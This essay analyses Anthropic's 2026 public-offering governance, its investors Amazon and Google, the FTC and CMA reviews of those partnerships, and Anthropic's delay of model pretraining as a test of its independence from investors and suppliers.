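Vonk (2026) sums up the prospectus in *Anthropic goes public* by writing that investors "pay but don't decide". Amazon and Google do not elect any directors. Class A shareholders and the founders' company vote on the directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' single Class F share always has 50.1% of that vote, so the founders can win even if every other shareholder opposes them.

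The trust is less powerful than its majority suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, with the trust taking charge only once enough of them have left. Rijo found in the filing's exhibits that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, also votes the shares of two charities. These arrangements strengthen the founders against the trust and the public shareholders but give no power to the cloud providers.

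Just before the offering, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of its capital stock afterwards and Google 13.7%, or about 28% between them. The projection assumed a price of $74 a share. Anthropic then sold more shares than it had assumed, at a higher price, so both percentages are probably slightly lower.

Both companies also face limits on how much they can own. Google's agreement allowed for a smaller purchase if the full one would have taken it past a certain threshold, with a note covering the rest of the money. Rijo reported that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, which appears to conflict with a projected 14.7%. The cap may be calculated differently, for example by including all shares employees could still receive, or it may apply only to some of the ways Amazon can acquire shares.

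Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon's shares therefore have no vote while Amazon owns them, but would gain one if a pension fund bought them. Even if Amazon and Google sold all their shares, the founders would keep 50.1% of the vote, because Anthropic defined their portion as a fixed share of the total.

Anthropic's investors' rights agreement is also among the exhibits. Such agreements usually let large investors register their shares for sale and receive regular financial statements, though the right to the statements often ends when a company lists on a stock market. That right would add little for Amazon or Google now, since Anthropic has to publish quarterly accounts. Commercial contracts are the usual source of access to weekly revenue figures, model outputs or engineers on a partner's team, which public accounts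 don't provide, and a listing does not end those contracts.

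## Whether the terms limit Anthropic's independence

A company can be independent in one sense and not in another. Legal control is the power to decide for a company through votes, board seats or vetoes. Material influence is weaker than legal control. The CMA, the UK competition authority, uses the term for the lowest level of influence over a company's policy that lets the CMA review a deal as a merger, where "policy" means how managers run the business, including its strategic direction. Commercial dependence requires no legal rights. It exists when a company needs another's money, computing or customers so badly that it avoids decisions that might put them at risk.

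Amazon and Google do not legally control Anthropic, since its founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust choose the directors. The two investors' stakes are capped at 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google, but Zinner reports that each investor can waive its own cap. Amazon's right to do so may explain how Anthropic could project a 14.7% stake for it. More non-voting shares would give Amazon more of the profits but no more votes, so the dispute is about material influence and commercial dependence.

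FTC staff studied competition, not whether Anthropic remains free to pursue its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Conclusions about that freedom are inferences from evidence that staff gathered for another reason, and a term can matter to competition without affecting that freedom, or the reverse. For example, a parity term restricts how a developer sells its models but has no bearing on whether it thinks a model is safe. A huge bill from a supplier with no shares in Anthropic and no rival model might not interest a competition authority, but it would put the same pressure on Anthropic to keep growing.

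### The argument for concern and its weak points

The argument has four steps:

1. Anthropic needs computing on a scale that few companies can supply.
2. Two of its suppliers, Amazon and Google, are also investors with contractual rights and access to confidential information.
3. Both sell models that compete with Claude.
4. They can therefore shape Anthropic's choices without a vote.

The companies' own documents support the point about computing. The staff report quotes one that described the quality of AI results as "mostly constrained" by the computing available for training, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025). One participant in the partnerships also believed that only a few companies could surpass the best models of the time.

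Anthropic has added many suppliers since 2025, which weakens Amazon's and Google's influence over it and makes it less dependent on any one company than it was in 2023. But it still gets much of its computing from companies that also finance it, including some of the new suppliers. Microsoft owns shares in Anthropic, and Rijo found that Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent as interest-bearing notes instead of cash.

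Amazon's contractual rights in 2024 were broader than Google's are known to have been. Like Google, Amazon could consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). It could also "address" Anthropic on its concerns about such issues. The CMA redacted a further right in the full decision, but its separate summary describes a "right of first notification" about any potential change of control. If another company tried to take over Anthropic, Amazon would hear of it early enough to make a counteroffer.

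That right could have discouraged other bidders, who would have had to expect Amazon to bid against them, though it gave Amazon no power to buy Anthropic or block a sale. The right matters less now because the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so a buyer would almost certainly need their agreement.

Consultations are private, so Amazon or Google could use one to change a decision at Anthropic without outsiders knowing. This weakens the usual defense of consultation rights, which is that nobody has shown this happening. The defense also doesn't apply to confidential information, which an investor can use to plan its own products without asking Anthropic for anything.

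Amazon and Google would each prefer customers to choose their own models, but each also owns around a seventh of Anthropic and gains when Claude sells. They also compete with each other, so if Amazon pressed Anthropic to keep a feature off Google's cloud, Google would have a strong reason to help Anthropic refuse. Having two rival backers protects Anthropic much less when they want the same thing, and both want it to buy more computing and sell more through their marketplaces.

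The CMA's merger guidance, as the CMA summarized it in its Google decision, describes two ways an investor without a vote could influence a company. The investor could threaten to withdraw a loan unless the company follows a particular policy. Even without a threat, the company could become less willing to pursue a strategy because it expects a conflict with the investor. This second kind of influence would be very hard to prove or rule out.

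The public evidence that Anthropic's commitments narrow its choices is stronger than the evidence that its investors direct them. In its stock market filing, which Kahn quotes, Anthropic wrote that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for the computing it has ordered. It would have to do so even if Amazon and Google owned no shares.

### How the commissioners and a critic read the study

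Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC during the study, said in the agency's press release that the report showed how partnerships with big technology companies can create lock-in, deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI, and reveal sensitive information. Lock-in and the loss of sensitive information are risks for Anthropic itself, while depriving start-ups would mostly affect its competitors.

Two of the five commissioners dissented in part. Ferguson voted to publish the report because Congress and the public "deserve to understand how these partnerships work" (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). But he objected to section 5, on possible consequences, and told readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He thought the study, which took less than a year and covered only three partnerships, was too limited to support broad conclusions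 about the industry "or even about the partnerships themselves".

Ferguson complained that staff had guessed at effects they had not studied, but he was not defending the cloud companies. In the same statement, he called AI perhaps the most significant challenge yet to the dominance of the largest technology companies, and he urged the FTC to make sure those companies do not blunt that challenge by controlling AI innovators. This is close to the worry behind the four-step argument.

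Melissa Holyoak joined that dissent and also wrote separately. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) wrote that the report "leaves no doubt" about the cloud companies' significant role in shaping AI products and markets. She suggested that the FTC might later look at whether contracts between cloud companies and developers contain design requirements that restrict free speech, but she gave no example of such a term from the three partnerships. Still, a contract term that let a partner set rules for a model's behavior would bear more directly on a developer's mission than most of what staff examined.

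The harshest criticism came from outside the FTC, in Steidler's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, an article for the Lexington Institute, a US think tank. Steidler argued that the study had found nothing and compared Khan to a prosecutor whose case ends in an acquittal. Steidler also cited the $178 billion in venture funding that US companies raised in 2024 as evidence of healthy competition.

Steidler was right that staff reported no violation and no measured harm. But staff had said that they were not assessing the partnerships' effect on competition, so the absence of such findings does not clear the partnerships. Plentiful funding for start-ups also does not show how freely Anthropic can act, because a market can have many competitors while one of them relies heavily on two suppliers.

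The commissioners disagreed far more about predictions than about facts. Neither dissent disputes the staff's account of the contract terms, so both sides accepted the facts behind the claims about investors' rights and rival models. The claim that those rights give investors real influence over Anthropic is the kind of inference that Ferguson wanted left out.

### What the UK authority decided

The CMA reviewed Anthropic's partnerships with Google and Amazon in 2024 and closed both cases without an in-depth investigation. It ruled on material influence only in the Google case.

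UK law lets the CMA review a deal as a merger only if it meets two conditions. First, the companies must have ceased to be distinct, which they have if one gains material influence over the other. Second, either the target's UK turnover must exceed £70 million (the threshold at the time) or the companies must together supply at least 25% of some good or service in the UK.

The CMA closed the Amazon case on 27 September 2024 because the deal was too small to meet its thresholds for review. Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million, and the CMA found no product for which the two companies together reached a 25% share. It therefore did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, which Amazon had consistently denied. The CMA wrote only that agreements on computing and distribution can confer material influence if they make a developer dependent enough, and that consultation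 rights can contribute to it.

The decision of 19 November 2024 on Google did answer the question, and the answer was no. The CMA gave these main reasons:

- Google had no votes and no right to a board seat.
- Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and their interests might differ from Google's.
- Anthropic appeared to have arranged its computing, sales channels and funding so as not to depend on a single supplier.
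- None of the agreements on computing, distribution or funding let Google materially influence Anthropic's commercial policy, for example by requiring its consent to a course of action.
- The companies' internal documents recorded a great deal of contact, but it was mostly technical, and the CMA found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google's interests.

The internal documents are the most valuable part of this evidence. The CMA read many of them and looked specifically for signs of influence, which FTC staff did not report doing systematically. Its finding is the best available answer to concerns about Anthropic's independence, at least for Google up to November 2024.

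The CMA's finding that Google lacked influence over Anthropic is a poor guide to Amazon's influence, which the CMA left undecided. The finding rested partly on Anthropic having Amazon as its primary cloud provider and as another large, expert investor. The same reasoning gives less reassurance about Amazon, because Google was the secondary provider and had the weaker known position.

The facts have also changed since the decisions. The CMA limited its Google ruling to the partnership "in its current form", and Google has since invested billions more. At the exchange rate the CMA used, £70 million was about $88 million, or roughly half of one percent of Anthropic's worldwide revenue in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic would probably no longer be too small for the CMA to review a deal with it. The CMA can refer a completed deal for in-depth review only within four months of its completion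 or of the material facts coming to light, so the CMA would probably need a new transaction to return to the subject.

Engadget ran the headline *The UK approves Google's $2 billion investment in Anthropic*, but the CMA had found that it lacked the power to review the deal. An Anthropic spokesperson said afterwards that the company's partners and investors reduced neither the independence of its governance nor its freedom to work with other companies. Both claims fit the public record, but they don't cover whether Anthropic depends on those partners and investors commercially.

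### A test case: delaying a model

A decision to delay a model for safety or security reasons is a good test of Anthropic's independence, because Anthropic's mission and its partners' income are most likely to conflict there. In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic disclosed that it had held off pre-training its next frontier base model for more than a month while it improved its protections against theft (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). Anyone who stole a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) could run the model themselves. Anthropic warned investors that similar pauses could delay revenue and let competitors pull ahead.

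On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January. The aim was to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Alignment here means how well the model follows human intentions and values. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision. The delay may affect the same model as the earlier pause.

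Anthropic must make its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it pauses training. Sean notes that payments are due only as the suppliers deliver capacity, so a late data center postpones them, but a pause that Anthropic chooses out of caution does not. Even the flexible SpaceXAI contract would not reduce the cost of a six-week pause, because it has a 90-day notice period.

The main cost is therefore computing that Anthropic pays for but cannot use well. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, or about $370 million a week. If all its research computing sat idle for six weeks, it would waste about $2.2 billion. The actual waste should be much lower, because pre-training is only part of that research and Anthropic can use the machines to serve customers or study alignment instead.

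A delay could also affect the part of Google's remaining funding that is tied to revenue targets. Those targets cover twelve months, so a brief delay would barely change the total. If revenue were otherwise steady, losing a tenth of it for two months would reduce the total by less than 2%. A year without a competitive new model could cause Anthropic to miss the target, and Google would then have to choose between enforcing it and waiving it. Of the terms made public, the revenue condition comes closest to giving an investor bargaining power.

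Amazon's remaining funding depends on Anthropic reaching milestones for computing capacity rather than revenue. Postponing one training run need not affect the funding as long as Anthropic keeps taking on capacity. But if Anthropic decided to grow more slowly overall for safety reasons, it could reach the milestones and receive the money later.

Amazon and Google could argue against delaying a model release if their 2024 consultation rights still apply and a delay counts as a "significant business issue". The CMA removed the examples of such issues from both decisions, so the public can't tell whether they include model releases. No published term lets either company overrule Anthropic. Anthropic's long-term commitment to offer future models on Bedrock, as the CMA describes it, includes no release date.

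A parity term, if Anthropic has one, could hinder a cautious release in stages, though it would still let Anthropic hold a model back everywhere at once. A developer that wanted to try a model on its own API for a month before offering it through cloud providers might have to launch on its partner's cloud at the same time.

Anthropic did delay its models, which is strong evidence that neither its partners nor its bills prevent it from doing so. But this was a fairly easy test of its independence. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and sell Claude, so they also lose if someone steals it. Anthropic also had nearly twice as much in cash and short-term investments as it owed over the following year. Its shares rose roughly 7% after the November announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), though the rise can't be credited to the delay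 alone because the announcement covered several subjects and came amid rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption.

Competitors may influence Anthropic's pace more than its partners do. In October, Mowshowitz read the filing as saying that Anthropic would not slow down alone and would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. The November delay is evidence against the first claim, since Anthropic acted without waiting for other companies. But its willingness to slow down alone has limits. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model can help build the next one, and Nolan reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. Competition could lead a company to set such limits without any investor intervening.

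### The FTC's demand of October 2026

Squire Patton Boggs predicted in January 2025 that the FTC's incoming Republican majority, with Ferguson as chair, would look more closely at large technology companies' role in AI. The firm also thought the staff report was too heavily qualified to be a strong basis for enforcement.

In October 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic a civil investigative demand. Like the 2024 order, it is compulsory, but Almazora reports that it seeks material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. The reported subjects do not include Amazon's and Google's investments or the rights that came with them.
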